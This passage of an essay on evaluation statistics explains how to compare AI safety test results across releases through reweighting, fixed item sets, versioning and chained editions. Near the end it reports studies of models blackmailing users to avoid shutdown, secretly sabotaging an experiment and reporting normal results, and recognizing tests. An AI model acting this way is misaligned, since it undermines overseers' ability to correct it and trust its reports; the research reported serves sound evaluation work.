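*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports the most detailed experiment on this, described earlier, in which scores shifted by several points with the mix of subjects. The researchers built BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks with about 839,000 questions in 10 languages, and labeled each question by subject, skill and other features. For the experiment, they selected 32,954 English and 21,541 Korean questions and drew each test in one of four ways: at random, stratified by subject, with the subject shares of MixEval, or with those of Chatbot Arena. Both are well-known evaluations, but about a quarter of Chatbot Arena's questions concern the humanities and social sciences, compared with more than half of MixEval's.

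The English results for three of the 15 models, as average accuracy with rank in brackets, show how far the order can move:

| Model | Random | Stratified | MixEval mix | Chatbot Arena mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.4% (1) | 70.4% (1) | 72.0% (1) | 72.7% (2) |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.6% (2) | 69.3% (2) | 70.7% (2) | 74.4% (1) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 67.3% (5) | 64.0% (4) | 65.3% (6) | 67.8% (3) |

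The change at the top fits the category scores. Qwen3-30B is nearly ten points better than Qwen3-Next-80B on technology questions but 2.5 points worse on the humanities and social sciences. In Korean, by contrast, the same three models came first, second and third under all four mixes.

The researchers also compared each model's ranks between each pair of sampling methods and found statistically significant differences in 53.3% of the English comparisons and 54.4% of the Korean ones. These percentages measure how common the shifts are but not how large, because with 100 simulated tests per method, even a small, consistent shift can be significant.

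Weighting the results for a particular use can also change which model comes first. For a Korean counseling assistant, the researchers weighted psychology at 0.5, social intelligence at 0.3, and topics from work, family and daily life at 0.2. Qwen3-32B came first with 68.4%, ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B with 67.8%. On the stratified Korean test, Qwen3-32B had been almost four points behind.

Rankings were more stable under reweighting in a medical benchmark. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models judged the urgency of patients' need for care, using 527 clear cases from five sources. Half the cases were emergencies, which the models recognized best. Giving the four levels of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy, but no model moved more than three places, and the best and worst stayed the same. Leaving out one source at a time had larger effects,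 changing individual scores by up to 13.5 points. Without the Reddit cases, GPT-5-mini dropped from third to eighth.

In both studies, the mix affected scores more reliably than it affected the order of models with very different scores. This is only limited reassurance for an alignment trend, which usually compares successive releases from one company. Those releases may have similar scores, and the size of the change matters as well as its direction.

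Reweighting also depends on accurate category labels. BenchHub's automatic classifier assigned the right subject to 87.1% of the questions in a validation set. If 10% of the items in each half of Model B's test were mislabeled, the items labeled ordinary would have a failure rate of 2.4% and those labeled hard 13.6%. The rate adjusted to the 80/20 standard would then be 4.6% instead of 3.8%, so the adjustment would remove only about four fifths of the distortion in the crude rate.

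### Precision and effective sample size

An adjusted rate has a standard error like any other estimate. If the model's results on different items are independent, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2 \, \frac{r_i(1-r_i)}{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of items in category $i$. Anderson and Rosenberg use a formula of the same form for death rates, with a Poisson variance because people enter and leave a population. A test has a fixed number of items, so the binomial variance above is the better fit.

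Model B's test had 500 items in each category. The standard error is 0.48 percentage points for its adjusted rate of 3.8% and 0.83 points for its crude rate of 8.0%. Reweighting therefore made the estimate more precise in percentage points. This may seem odd, because survey researchers usually expect unequal weights to reduce precision.

They often measure the loss with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. If item $j$ has weight $w_j$, the effective sample size is

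$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Moving from a 50/50 test to an 80/20 standard gives each ordinary item a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each hard item a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,360, so the effective sample by Kish's formula is 1,000² / 1,360 = 735. That is a loss of about a quarter of the sample, even though the standard error fell.

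The formula uses only the weights, so it is exact only when results vary equally on all items. Here, the variance of a single result, $r(1-r)$, is 0.0099 for an ordinary item and 0.1275 for a hard one, about 13 times as much. The 80/20 standard gives hard items less weight, which lowers the variance of the reweighted result by more than the uneven weights raise it.

The two standard errors also belong to different quantities, a rate of 3.8% and a rate of 8.0%. To find out whether reweighting really costs anything, the developer should compare the reweighted test with a new test of 1,000 items drawn in the target mix:

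| Target mix | Model B's adjusted rate | SE from the 50/50 test | SE from 1,000 items in the target mix | Items in the target mix needed to match the 50/50 test | Kish's effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 3.8% | 0.48 | 0.58 | 1,461 | 735 |
| 20/80 | 12.2% | 1.28 | 1.02 | 634 | 735 |

Kish's formula gives the 50/50 test an effective sample size of 735 for both targets, because both use the same two weights, 1.6 and 0.4, with their places swapped. The actual effective sample size is above 1,000 for the 80/20 target and below 735 for the 20/80 target. The formula is useful as a quick warning about uneven weights, but the developer should report the standard error itself.

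A test does not need the same mix of items as the standard. The most precise design allots items to each category in proportion to its share of the standard mix times the standard deviation of its results. For Model B and an 80/20 standard, that means 527 ordinary items and 473 hard ones, which is close to the test it took. A developer can safely include many extra hard items and then weight them down.

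### Weighting single items

The weights 1.6 and 0.4 are examples of a general rule. An item's weight is its probability under the standard mix divided by its probability of entering the test:

$$w_j = \frac{\text{target probability of item } j}{\text{sampling probability of item } j}, \qquad \text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\sum_j w_j y_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if the model fails on the item and 0 if it does not. Model B's five ordinary failures count 1.6 each and its 75 hard failures 0.4 each. That makes 38 weighted failures per 1,000 items, or 3.8% again.

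The rule becomes necessary when sampling probabilities vary from item to item. Suppose all the simulated conversations in a developer's bank count equally in the standard, but the developer wants to test more of the long ones. Each is therefore drawn with a probability proportional to its length. A conversation of 20 turns is then ten times as likely to enter the test as one of two turns, and should get a tenth of the weight. If the test ends up with 900 long conversations and 100 short ones, a single failure on a short one moves the adjusted rate by about half a percentage point. Kish's effective sample size is only 331, which is a good guide to the loss of precision here if long and short conversations have similar failure rates. Some analysts cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate less variable but moves it back toward the unweighted result.

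Developers must record the sampling probabilities when they draw the items. Many alignment tests consist of prompts that experts wrote one by one, which have no sampling probability. Developers can still weight these prompts by category, but they then have to assume that the prompts in each category are typical of the situations it represents.

### Raking

A developer may know, for example, that 20% of tasks in the standard mix are hard and 40% are in languages other than English, but not how many are both. Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, adjusts the weights to match one set of shares, then the other, and repeats until they match both.

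Suppose that Model B's 1,000 items divide by language as follows:

| | English: failures/items | Other languages: failures/items | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4/400 (1%) | 1/100 (1%) | 80% |
| Hard | 30/300 (10%) | 45/200 (22.5%) | 20% |
| Target share | 60% | 40% | |

The developer first multiplies the weights of ordinary items by 1.6 and those of hard items by 0.4. The difficulty shares are now right, but English has 76% of the weight instead of 60%. The developer then scales the two language groups to 60% and 40%, which puts the difficulty shares slightly off, so they need adjusting again. After two full rounds, every cell is within 0.1 percentage points of its final share: 51.8% for ordinary English items, 28.2% for ordinary items in other languages, 8.2% for hard English items and 11.8% for hard items in other languages. The adjusted failure rate is 4.3%.

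Raking preserves the association between difficulty and language in the original test, where hard items are more likely than ordinary ones to be in a language other than English (odds ratio 2.67). If difficulty and language were unrelated in the standard population, the correct figure would be 3.8%. The target shares alone allow any figure from 2.8%, if all hard tasks are in English, to 5.3%, if none are. A developer who rakes the weights should therefore check whether the association in the test is realistic, or else report the range.

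### Empty and tiny categories

Reweighting can't show how a model behaves in a kind of situation that the developer never sampled. If 5% of the standard mix consists of tasks in which several agents work together and the test has none, there is no failure rate to weight for that category. A developer who drops the category and rescales the rest to 100% is assuming that the model fails there as often as it does on average elsewhere. It is more honest to publish the failure rate for the 95% that the test covers, along with the lowest and highest possible rates for the whole mix. If the model fails on 6% of the covered part, its overall failure rate is between 5.7%, if it never fails in the missing category, and 10.7%, if it always does.

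A category with very few items can make the adjusted rate unstable and its standard error too small. If ten items carry 20% of the weight, one different response moves the adjusted rate by two points. If the model passes all ten, the category adds nothing to the standard error, even though ten passes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

Writing more items for a small category is the only remedy that adds information. When that is impossible, the developer can merge the category with a similar one, preferably before seeing any results, but this may hide a change of mix within the merged category. The developer can also use a statistical model that pulls a small category's rate toward the rates of the others. This steadies the estimate but tends to conceal categories in which the tested model behaves unusually badly, which are often what the test was meant to find.

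### Indirect standardization

Direct standardization requires a failure rate for every category. Some system cards may give only the total number of failures and the number of items of each kind. An analyst can then turn the method around by taking category rates from a reference model, applying them to the new model's own mix, and comparing the failures that result with those that occurred:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{observed failures}}{\text{expected failures}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i r_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

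Epidemiologists call this the standardized mortality ratio. Westergaard's comparison of actual and expected deaths among Danish doctors was an early example. For Model B, with Model A as the reference, the analyst would expect 110 failures in 1,000 items and observe 80, a ratio of 0.73. This is the Paasche index of the previous section. The method also works well with tiny categories, because it does not require estimating the new model's rate in each one.

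The trap is to compare two such ratios with each other. Suppose that the reference rates are 2% on ordinary items and 20% on hard ones, and that models C and D behave identically, failing on 4% of ordinary items and 20% of hard ones. They take tests with different mixes:

| | Mix (ordinary/hard) | Observed failures per 1,000 | Expected failures per 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80/20 | 72 | 56 | 1.29 |
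| Model D | 20/80 | 168 | 164 | 1.02 |

Model C appears to be 29% worse than the reference and Model D only 2% worse, but both fail twice as often as the reference on ordinary items and at the same rate on hard ones. Each model's overall ratio is an average of these two ratios, 2.0 and 1.0, weighted by the expected failures in each category. Ordinary items account for 16 of the 56 expected failures on C's test but only 4 of the 164 on D's, so the models' shared weakness on these items barely affects D's result.

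The error is harder to notice when an analyst converts the ratios back into rates, as is common in health statistics. If the reference model's crude rate is 5.6%, multiplying each ratio by it gives "adjusted" failure rates of 7.2% for C and 5.7% for D. These look like directly standardized rates, but each still depends on the mix of its own test. Each ratio fairly compares one model with the reference on that model's test. Two ratios are safely comparable only if the tests have the same mix, or if each model's failure rates differ from the reference rates by the same factor in every category.

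## Keeping the test items fixed and running older models again

The fixed-basket design gives every model the same items with the same weights, which deals with both a changed mix of categories and harder items within a category. Reweighting can correct only for the changed mix.

Suppose item $j$ has weight $w_j$, and models A and B fail on it with probabilities $p_j^A$ and $p_j^B$. The difference between their failure rates is

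$$\sum_j w_j \, p_j^B - \sum_j w_j \, p_j^A = \sum_j w_j \,(p_j^B - p_j^A)$$

The weights are the same for both models, so the mix component is zero. Each term compares the two models on a single item, so swapping easy items for hard ones cannot affect the result either. The formula contains no categories, so nobody has to label the items. In the earlier example with chat and agentic items, Model B would have failed on 6.2% of A's test, against 5.6% for A. The developer would have seen that B was worse without separating the two kinds of item.

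Keeping the test items fixed ensures that, apart from chance, any difference in results comes from the models. But a fixed set can still be a poor test, because the difference might not appear on other items. The test that made GPT-4 look so much worse, for example, used a fixed set containing only prime numbers.

### What to freeze

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the items, with a weight for each.
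2. Fix the grader, including its instructions and, if a model does the grading, the exact version of that model.
3. Fix the settings, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message), the tools, the reasoning effort, the time limit and the number of runs per item.
4. Give the whole package a version number and store it with every result.
5. Score every model on every item, and keep the responses.

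Simulated conversations are harder to keep fixed than single prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes tests in which policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, goals and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the user's messages. These messages depend on the tested model's replies, so two models tested with the same specification will have different conversations. A developer can still keep the specification and the model that plays the user the same. If a more persuasive model played the user, failure rates could rise even if no specification changed.

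Adding a system prompt can reverse which of two models does better on the same test prompts. Anthropic tested its models on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 failed on 3.35% of them and its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on 2.29%. With the claude.ai system prompt, Sonnet 5 failed on 0.80% and Sonnet 4.6 on 1.71%. Both differences were well outside the stated errors. Anthropic attributes Sonnet 5's higher failure rate without a system prompt mainly to questions about illegal substances, where its advice on reducing harm sometimes included specific doses.

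The developer has to decide whether the system prompt is part of the test or part of the model. Using the same prompt for every model compares the models themselves, while using each model's deployed prompt compares the products. Either is reasonable, as long as the developer makes the same choice for the whole series. Reasoning settings need a similar decision. Anthropic averages results with and without extended reasoning for its Sonnet and Opus models, but reports only results with reasoning for Fable and Mythos models, which always use it.

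Even which model produced a response can be uncertain. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response. The evaluators noticed, and compared Fable 5 with other models both on the tasks it had completed alone and on those where Opus 4.8 had contributed. An evaluator who saved only the responses and the name of the requested model would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

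Software should save all these details automatically. Anthropic (2026) published its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Two days later it corrected the effort level reported for Fable 5's best result on one capability test from "max" to "high". Someone repeating the test from the original text would have used the wrong setting.

### Version numbers and two ways to stay comparable

A test eventually has to change, if only because someone finds a bug. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a guide for users of an open collection of AI tests, describes a scheme that gives each test a version such as 3-A. The number changes when results may no longer be comparable, for example after a change to the prompts, dataset, scoring or time limit. The letter changes when only the way of calling the test is different, for example when an option is renamed, so results from 3-A and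 3-B are comparable.

The guide's example is MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. In February 2026 it moved from version 3-A to 4-B, mainly because the maintainers raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes. A model with more time may produce better work, so someone who tested GPT-4o before the change and GPT-5 after it could mistake the effect of the longer limit for progress.

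Inspect Evals offers two remedies. The evaluator can backfill, which means running the older model again on the new version, or can freeze the old version and run the new model on that. The guide's accuracy figures are illustrative and do not come from real tests, but together they fill all four cells:

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

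The mismatched comparison, 90.9% against 95.5%, gives a gain of 4.6 points. Freezing the test items gives a gain of 3.1 points, and backfilling, which runs the older model on the new items, gives 3.5. Kitagawa's averaging attributes 3.3 of the 4.6 points to the change in models and 1.3 to the new test version. Matching the versions removes a bias but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from a small sample. The illustrative standard errors run from 4.4 to 7 points, and the guide advises treating differences within about two standard errors as noise, which includes all of these gains.

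Freezing the test requires fewer runs, since only the new model has to run. Backfilling requires more with each release. If a developer changes the test every time and reruns all earlier models, the tenth release requires ten runs, and all ten releases together require 55, compared with 10 for a frozen test. Inspect Evals warns that rerunning can be expensive, especially for agents and large datasets. However, backfilling gives the developer results on the current test, with its bugs fixed and its newer situations included. A sensible compromise is to backfill two or three reference models every time and the rest only after major revisions.

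An old version of a test can also stop working. The changelog for MLE-bench 3-A records that the maintainers dropped a competition about identifying whales because it had become unavailable. Evaluators who plan to keep a version usable should store copies of the data, the software and the grading model, and periodically check that an old model still gets its old score.

### Two models that Anthropic could not run again

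Older models can be run on revised tests only if they are still available. Before releasing Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic substantially revised its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats and adversarial tactics. It warned that where test content had changed, scores for earlier models could differ from those in earlier system cards. The results chart shows "n/a" for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, whose own system card was only three weeks old. Anthropic had withdrawn both models in response to a US export control directive, so it left them out of the revised tests.

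Anthropic was right to leave the cells empty, because copying the two models' scores from the earlier version would have led readers to compare results from different tests. The single-turn prompts were less of a problem, and the Sonnet 5 card gives both models' results on them.

Anthropic presumably still had the model files, so keeping access takes more than storage. A developer needs a way to run old models internally after public service ends, with their original settings, and legal permission to do so. Outside evaluators usually lose access to a closed model on the day its developer retires it. They can prepare by running each model on a large reserve of unused items while it is still available, so that a later edition of the test can use items the old model has already answered. Saved responses also allow regrading when the grader changes, but they don't cover items the model was never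 given.

The interruption seems to have been temporary. In its September 1 card, Anthropic again compared multi-turn results with those of Mythos 5, this time for Mythos 5.1.

As of late 2026, Anthropic keeps a standard suite, updates it often and compares each new model with a few recent ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes results on the standard evaluations as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. In multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 did better in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. The updates affect comparisons between cards. For example, Anthropic reported results for Opus 5 in July on an updated test of influence campaigns. The Sonnet 5 card also notes that scores for earlier models differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates",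 even on single-turn prompts. As with OpenAI's cards, readers should therefore compare models only within one card.

Claims that a model has set a record need the same care. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioral audit, a suite of thousands of simulated scenarios. It also says that Anthropic has broadened its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. If any of the new material went into the audit, the record holds only in comparison with models that Anthropic ran on the new version. The audit's section in the Sonnet 5 card has six parts. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, has a contents list that goes up to at least a ninth part, on whether the model publishes harmful content to public software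 registries. Some of the growth may reflect fuller reporting on a more capable model.

### How a fixed set goes bad

A set that never changes gradually becomes less informative, and the commonest reason is saturation. In Anthropic's single-turn child safety tests, all six models in the Sonnet 5 card gave harmless responses to at least 99.88% of harmful requests without a system prompt, and three of them reached 100%. Hardly any room is left for a better model to show it. To detect a halving of the failure rate four times out of five, a developer needs about 200 items per model if the rate falls from 20% to 10%, but about 4,700 if it falls from 1% to 0.5%. (These figures assume separate samples. Paired significance tests, which a fixed set makes possible, can need fewer.)

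A saturated safety test is still worth running because it can detect when a new model has become less safe. If the next model failed 3% of a saturated set of child safety prompts, the developer would want to know before release. But measuring improvement requires harder items. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced more difficult safeguard tests in February, and OpenAI replaced its standard set for the same reason.

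A high average does not by itself prove saturation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, analyzed 158 benchmarks using scores from the technical reports of 117 models. They mostly cover capabilities, but the statistics carry over:

| Benchmark | Average score, weighted toward stronger models | Spread of the middle 80% of models |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92% | 14 points |
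| Tau2-bench Telecom (customer service) | 89% | 64 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 38% | 30 points |

GSM8K and the telecom test have similar average scores, but scores on the telecom test still vary widely between models. Before retiring a test, a developer should look at the spread of scores among the models of interest. For an alignment trend, these models are usually the last few releases, which may have similar scores even when the spread across all models is wide.

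Leakage, where test items or close copies of them enter the training data, is harder to see. A model can then score well because it was trained on the items. Keeping them secret helps, but testing a model on a company's servers means sending the company the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to do its verified runs on Claude Fable 5 because it did not want its private questions to fall under Anthropic's data-retention requirement. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between protecting the items and scoring every model on them.

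Old models can help to measure leakage. Suppose the evaluator writes fresh items to the same specification and runs both sets on two models, one of which finished training before the original items existed:

| | Original items | Fresh items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Newer model | 3% | 9% | 6 points |

The older model cannot have seen either set, so its 2-point higher failure rate on the fresh items suggests that they are slightly harder. The newer model's gap is 4 points wider, and familiarity with the original items is a likely explanation. Between the two models, the failure rate fell from 12% to 9% on the fresh items, much less than the fall from 10% to 3% on the original set. Comparing the gaps assumes that the extra difficulty raises both models' failure rates by about the same number of points, which is only roughly true when those rates are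 far apart.

Developers may also train a model to behave well in known scenarios without ever using the test items. The best-known example in alignment is blackmail. In 2025, researchers described simulations in which models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Those tests cannot show whether its later models have become less willing to harm people in general or have mainly learned to avoid this kind of harm.

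Lynch and colleagues therefore wrote new scenarios and used an automated auditor to simulate them with models from six companies. They found four further kinds of failure: secretly changing code, helping a user conceal fraud, mislabeling transcripts to influence what happened later, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, the model worked in an AI laboratory on an experiment it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one run, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and reported a normal result. In the same scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 interfered openly in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5.

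Those four numbers are weak evidence of a trend, even though all the models faced the same scenario. The 95% intervals are wide (43% to 82% for Opus 4.6 and 11% to 47% for Opus 4.8), and Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. They also developed the scenario partly by trying it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because they were searching for failures, finding some does not show that the progress on blackmail was superficial. To find out whether it was, someone would have to write new scenarios without tuning them to any model, and run them on models from before and after the improvement.

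A model may also pass a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that the laboratory scenario might be an evaluation. Anthropic reports that such remarks appear significantly more often in Sonnet 5's outputs than in those of earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far. If this awareness keeps rising, a falling failure rate could partly reflect better detection of tests, and keeping the items fixed does not prevent that.

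The situations in a fixed set may stop being relevant. Anthropic revised its surveillance tests and added longer tasks in response to changes outside the test. A developer can keep a fixed core of items for comparison and report results on new situations separately until several models have been tested on them. Adding new items to the core without changing its version number would again make it hard to tell changes in the model from changes in the test items.

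### Items that move in opposite directions

Even on a sound fixed set, an unchanged average can hide large changes. The multi-turn results for Opus 5.5 moved in both directions at the level of categories, and single items can do the same. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends reporting two quantities together. If $d_j$ is the change in the score on item $j$, and there are $N$ items, then

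$$\text{net change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j d_j \qquad\qquad \text{item instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j |d_j|$$

If half the items improve by 20 points and the other half get worse by 20, the net change is zero and the instability is 20 points. Instability equals the size of the net change only when no two items move in opposite directions.

When each model answers each item once and either passes or fails, the change in failure rate and the item instability come from simple counts. Suppose Model A fails 60 of 1,000 items and its successor fails 58. The successor passes 38 of the items that Model A failed, but fails 36 that Model A passed. The failure rate fell by only 0.2 points, while item instability, the share of items whose result changed, is 7.4%. The 36 new failures could include something far more serious than the 38 that disappeared, and the failure rates alone would not show this.

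The measure comes from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), which tested one model at a time on benchmark questions with and without about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front. Across the paper's eight models and four benchmarks, Reynolds calculates a median absolute net change of 0.0068 and a median item instability of 0.0678. Accuracy typically moved by less than one percentage point, while the average item moved by nearly seven. Successive releases differ in much more than a meaningless preamble, so it would not be surprising if changes on individual items also cancelled out between releases. These figures do not measure that, and they concern capabilities rather than alignment.

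Part of the instability is random. If a model fails on an item with probability $p$, two independent runs will give different results on that item with probability $2p(1-p)$. If Model A had a 6% chance of failing on every item, two runs of it would disagree on about 11% of the items, so the 7.4 points in the example could be entirely noise. If Model A instead always failed on the same 60 items, two runs would agree completely, and the 7.4 points would reflect a real difference between the models. The developer can find out which case is closer by running the older model twice on the same edition.

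Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 responses per question in each condition, estimated how much instability chance alone would produce, and subtracted that from the instability they measured. The median of their 32 corrected figures is about 4.0 points. Reynolds's figure of 6.8 points evidently has no such correction, so about two fifths of it may be due to chance. The remainder is still several times the typical net change.

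Zhang and colleagues also averaged the losses on the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell by 2.1 points overall but by 26.2 points in that tenth, after correction for noise. The affected questions differed from model to model, with a mean correlation of zero on this benchmark. A developer therefore can't use one model's weak items to predict another's, and has to compare results item by item for each release. Using the same responses to choose the worst items and to measure their losses overstates the losses, because some of them are due to chance. Reynolds suggests using half of the responses to choose the items and the other half to measure the change.

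None of these statistics detects a failure that both models share. Reynolds gives an invented case in which ten of 100 items carry a high risk of harm under both conditions. The net change and the item instability are both zero, as they would be for a model that was safe on every item. A developer who reports changes should also list the items on which both the old and new models fail.

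## Joining successive editions into one series

A developer who has to revise a test but can't run every older model on the new edition can still build a long series out of short ones. In a chained design, the developer measures each change in behavior within one edition and then joins the changes:

1. Run at least one model on both editions, with the same grader and settings. This is the overlap.
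2. Within each edition, compare each model with its predecessor.
3. Starting from the overlap model's score on one edition, apply the changes measured on the other.

Suppose a developer tests Models 1 and 2 on edition 1, then writes a harder edition 2 and tests Models 2 and 3 on that:

| | Edition 1 | Edition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | not run |
| Model 2 | 2% | 20% |
| Model 3 | not run | 15% |

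Within each edition, the newer model fails less often than the older one, so the chain contains two improvements. Someone comparing only the models' first published failure rates (4%, 2% and 15%) would think Model 3 was by far the worst. The remaining problem is how to add up the two improvements.

### Points, ratios or log-odds

Model 3's failure rate on edition 2 is 5 percentage points lower than Model 2's, a reduction of a quarter. If the developer estimates Model 3's failure rate on edition 1 by subtracting 5 points from Model 2's 2%, the result is −3%, which is impossible. Reducing the 2% by a quarter gives 1.5%.

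The third option is to work with the odds of failure, $p/(1-p)$, or their logarithm, the log-odds. Model 2's odds on edition 1 are 2 to 98, and on edition 2 the odds fell from 20:80 to 15:85, so

$$\text{odds} = \frac{2}{98} \times \frac{15/85}{20/80} = 0.0144$$

which is a failure rate of about 1.4%. The chain can also run the other way, to estimate how Model 1 would have done on edition 2:

| Scale | Model 3 on edition 1 | Model 1 on edition 2 | What the scale assumes |
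|---|---|---|---|
| Points | −3% | 22% | The gap between two models, in points, is the same on both editions |
| Ratios | 1.5% | 40% | Edition 2 multiplies every model's failure rate by the same factor (here 10) |
| Log-odds | 1.4% | 34% | Edition 2 multiplies every model's odds of failure by the same factor (here 12.25) |

Ratios and log-odds give nearly the same result on edition 1, where failures are rare, but their results are 6 points apart on edition 2. The choice of scale therefore matters much more when a developer restates an old series in terms of the newest and hardest edition than when they extend the old series forward.

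Joining by ratios can also produce impossible rates. If Model 1 had failed on 12% of edition 1, this method would put its failure rate on edition 2 at 120%. The result also depends on whether the developer counts failures or safe responses. Model 2 responds safely to 98% of edition 1 and 80% of edition 2, and Model 3 responds safely to 85% of edition 2. Joining these rates by ratios gives Model 3 a safe-response rate of 104% on edition 1. Joining by log-odds always gives rates between 0% and 100%, and the result is the same for both counts.

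The best scale depends on what changed between the editions. If the developer padded the test with items that no model fails, every failure rate shrinks by the same factor, so ratios are exactly right. If the items became harder throughout, log-odds are usually a better guess. Choosing between scales takes a second overlap model, because any scale can be made to fit one. If the developer also ran Model 1 on edition 2, a result near 22%, 34% or 40% would favor one of the three scales, and a result of 15% would count against all of them.

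### How a chain drifts

A chain can go wrong even when the developer measures every link perfectly. Suppose a test has two categories, X and Y, and the developer adds items to X for a while:

| Period | Failure rate in X | Failure rate in Y | X's share of items | Crude rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

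Period 4 is identical to period 1, so the behavior component over the whole stretch should be zero. But adding up the behavior components of the three links gives something else:

| Link | Change in X's rate | With averaged weights | With the earlier period's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | +10 | 50% × 10 = +5.0 | 50% × 10 = +5.0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | −10 | 65% × (−10) = −6.5 | 80% × (−10) = −8.0 |
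| Sum | 0 | −1.5 | −3.0 |

This is chain drift. X's rate rose while X made up half the test and fell back while X had a larger weight, so the fall outweighs the rise. The averaged weights are Kitagawa's. The mix components of the same links add up to +1.5, so the total is still zero.

A developer who runs each new model and its predecessor on the edition already in place is using the earlier period's weights. The failure rate rises from 10% to 15% on the 50/50 edition, then falls from 18% to 10% on the 80/20 edition. Joining these comparisons by ratios makes the last model seem to fail 17% less often than the first, although the two behave identically.

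No choice of weights gives the right answer for every sequence of events. In this example, the later period's weights would give it (+5 and −5, which sum to zero), but only because of when the developer added the items. If the developer had added them one period sooner, just as X's rate rose, the changes would sum to +3 with the later weights, −3 with the earlier ones and zero with the averaged ones.

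The drift is an area on a graph with X's failure rate on the horizontal axis and X's share of the items on the vertical axis. With averaged weights, each link equals the area under the line between two periods, counted as negative when the line runs from right to left. The path here goes out along the 50% level, climbs to 80% and returns by a different route. It encloses a triangle 10 points wide and 30 points high, whose area of 1.5 points is the drift. The drift is zero if the share never changes or if the path goes back exactly the way it came.

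Evaluators are likely to produce this kind of loop. When failures rise in a category, a conscientious team writes more items for it, and the developer then trains the next model to do better there. The chain counts the deterioration at the category's old, small weight and the repair at its new, large weight, so the series drifts toward apparent improvement. Keeping the new items increases the drift. If X's share had stayed at 80% in period 4, the averaged links would have summed to −3 points, even though every category rate had returned to its starting value.

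The error grows with each cycle. After ten cycles, a chain in points would show an impossible fall of 15 points from a starting rate of 10%. A developer can detect the error by occasionally running a very old model on the newest edition and comparing the direct result with the chained one. Price statisticians have a formal version of this check, the multiperiod identity test, which adds a last link from the final period back to the first and checks that all the links multiply to 1.

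### Canned tuna and toilet paper

The best evidence on the size of chain drift comes from price indexes built on supermarket scanner data. Feenstra and Shapiro (2003), in *High-Frequency Substitution and the Measurement of Price Indexes*, used weekly sales of 316 varieties of canned tuna in 690 American stores. They compared prices in 1993 with typical prices in 1992, both directly (a fixed-base index) and by chaining the weekly changes:

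| Formula | Average price change, fixed base | Average price change, chained |
|---|---|---|
| Törnqvist | −3.6% | +0.7% |
| Laspeyres | −0.4% | +11.9% |

The Törnqvist index averages the spending shares of the two periods, so it is closer to Kitagawa's formula. By Feenstra and Shapiro's preferred measure, the cost-of-living index for tuna fell by 4.4%, and the fixed-base Törnqvist index gives nearly the same result.

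Shoppers bought most at the end of a sale, when stores tended to advertise it. In one store, a variety that normally cost 66 cents dropped to 33 cents for two weeks without an advertisement, and the store sold 7 tins the first week and 5 the second. The next week, the store advertised it at 49 cents and sold 213. The chained Törnqvist index therefore gave far more weight to the return to 66 cents than to the original drop. Over six months, the index for this variety and one other rose by 57%, although both prices ended where they began.

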